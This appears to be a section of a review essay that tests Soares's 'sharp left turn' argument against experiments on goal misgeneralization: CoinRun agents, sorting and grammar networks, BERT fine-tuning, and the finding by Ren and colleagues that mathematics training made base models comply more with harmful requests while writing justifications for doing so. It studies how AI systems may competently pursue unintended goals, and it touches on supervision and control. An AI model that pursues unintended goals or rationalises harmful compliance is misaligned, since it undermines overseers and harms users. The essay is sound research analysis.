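An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that at some point a system's abilities will extend far beyond its training environments but its alignment will not. He calls this a "sharp left turn". His argument and the work on goal misgeneralization can be combined into five premises.

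1. Training corrects a system's behavior only on the inputs that occur in training.
2. Several internal mechanisms, including ones with different goals, can produce the same behavior on those inputs.
3. On new inputs these mechanisms behave differently, and fit to the training data does not ensure that the system has the intended one.
4. Abilities extend to new situations more reliably than the intended goal does.
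5. A sufficiently capable system may therefore start to pursue an unintended goal competently, and tests made before its abilities spread would not have shown this.

The controlled experiments strongly support premises 1 to 3, at least as claims about what can happen. Sorting models with perfect scores used two algorithms, and networks with perfect grammar scores contained working versions of two rules. The experiments don't show that models usually end up using the unintended mechanism. Nearly every grammar network learned a single general rule when the training sentences were varied enough, and most sorting models learned the better algorithm when one layer started with slightly larger weights.

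The argument goes beyond most of this evidence in premise 4, that abilities extend further than goals. Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same general lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so training pulls systems toward those skills. He sees no comparable pull toward the goals developers want. His main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproduction. People now understand this but still use contraception and eat for pleasure.

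Addition, sorting and copying can't test this premise, because in those tasks a model has no goal that could generalize differently from its ability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls incompetent behavior on new inputs capability misgeneralization. To show how this differs from competently pursuing the wrong goal, it describes a system that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should make the system more competent on new inputs, but if the reward model is biased, it can also make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

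The video-game agents support premise 4 on a small scale, since they still avoided obstacles in the new setting but no longer pursued the coin. The change was modest, though, because only one object's position was new.

Ren and colleagues found that training language models on mathematics improved their science and programming but also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Before complying, the models sometimes wrote reasoning that justified the request, for example as serving educational purposes. The effect was much larger when the training data included long reasoning than when it contained only short solutions. Useful skills therefore carried over to new tasks more than caution did. But these were base models that had not gone through the usual safety training, so the result does not show a trained goal failing to carry over.

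The controlled experiments provide little evidence about the sudden change in premise 5. Some small models changed their mechanism late in training while their scores on familiar inputs stayed perfect, which shows that such scores can miss a change. But those models were still training on the same data, and most of the late changes in the grammar and parity tasks produced more general rules that gave more correct answers. None of the experiments involved a capable system that entered new domains and changed its goal. In the BERT experiments, further training mostly entrenched the central models' existing strategies.

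Soares acknowledges that early evidence is unlikely to settle the matter. He does not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence of alignment, because he expects such answers to improve before any sharp left turn. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI systems that passed certain capability thresholds without such a turn. He does not specify the thresholds, so his prediction is hard to test before a sharp left turn happens.

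### Replies from data, size and the nature of goals

Large language models train on a huge variety of text, which leaves fewer gaps than training on a video game whose coin never moves. In the coin experiments, even a few varied examples helped a lot, and pretraining on text steered most Pythia models toward the better permutation algorithm. But pretraining does not close every gap. Copies of BERT diverged on simple sentences even though BERT had already learned from ordinary text, and the image models had learned from captioned pictures. Broad data also help least with the situations that concern Soares, which no available data describe.

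A second reply is that larger models generalize better. They more often learned to add longer numbers, and the stronger models in the experiments of Ren and colleagues gained more on new subjects. The same mathematics training raised programming accuracy by 17.6 points in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model but by only 1.9 points in the 8-billion-weight version. However, larger models don't always vary less between runs. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large and the smaller BERT-base on the same paraphrase task, the estimated spread between runs was about ten times as large for BERT-large. A more capable system might also be better at pursuing a wrong goal, so greater ability doesn't necessarily resolve the concern about goals.

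Length may also be an unusually hard kind of shift, because small inaccuracies in attention grow on longer inputs and every extra output token is another chance for a mistake. Most new situations don't add these difficulties, so failure rates on 100-digit sums are a poor guide to failure rates elsewhere. But the underlying problem also appears without longer inputs, since the sentences in HANS were short and the test levels in CoinRun were much like the training levels.

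A sorting algorithm is right on a definite set of inputs, but a trained goal may also not be so well defined, because a system's behavior may come from many partial tendencies that no single goal describes. Langosco and colleagues found that the two main parts of their CoinRun agent, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. They also note that more than one goal could explain the same behavior. An agent that runs right, for example, could be heading for the end of the level or for the wall there, and they needed extra experiments to favor the first explanation.

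If goals are mixtures of this kind, training runs might differ by degree instead of falling into two clusters. Failures could then be milder, because a system with a slightly wrong mixture would still act acceptably in most situations. They could also be harder to detect, since no single test would separate good runs from bad ones. The experiments on algorithms don't favor either possibility.

Some writers argue, contrary to Soares, that alignment extends further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will act and how closely people will supervise them. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, criticizes a central argument of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.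 His approach to safety relies on controlling the options available to AI systems as well as their motivations.

Close supervision addresses the first premise most directly, because people can correct behavior in new situations and add those situations to the training data. The 2% result suggests that a few corrections can be enough. But Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had designed the game so that only the coin's position distinguished the two goals. With a system trained on ordinary text and many kinds of task, supervisors would first have to find out which features of the training data the system relies on.
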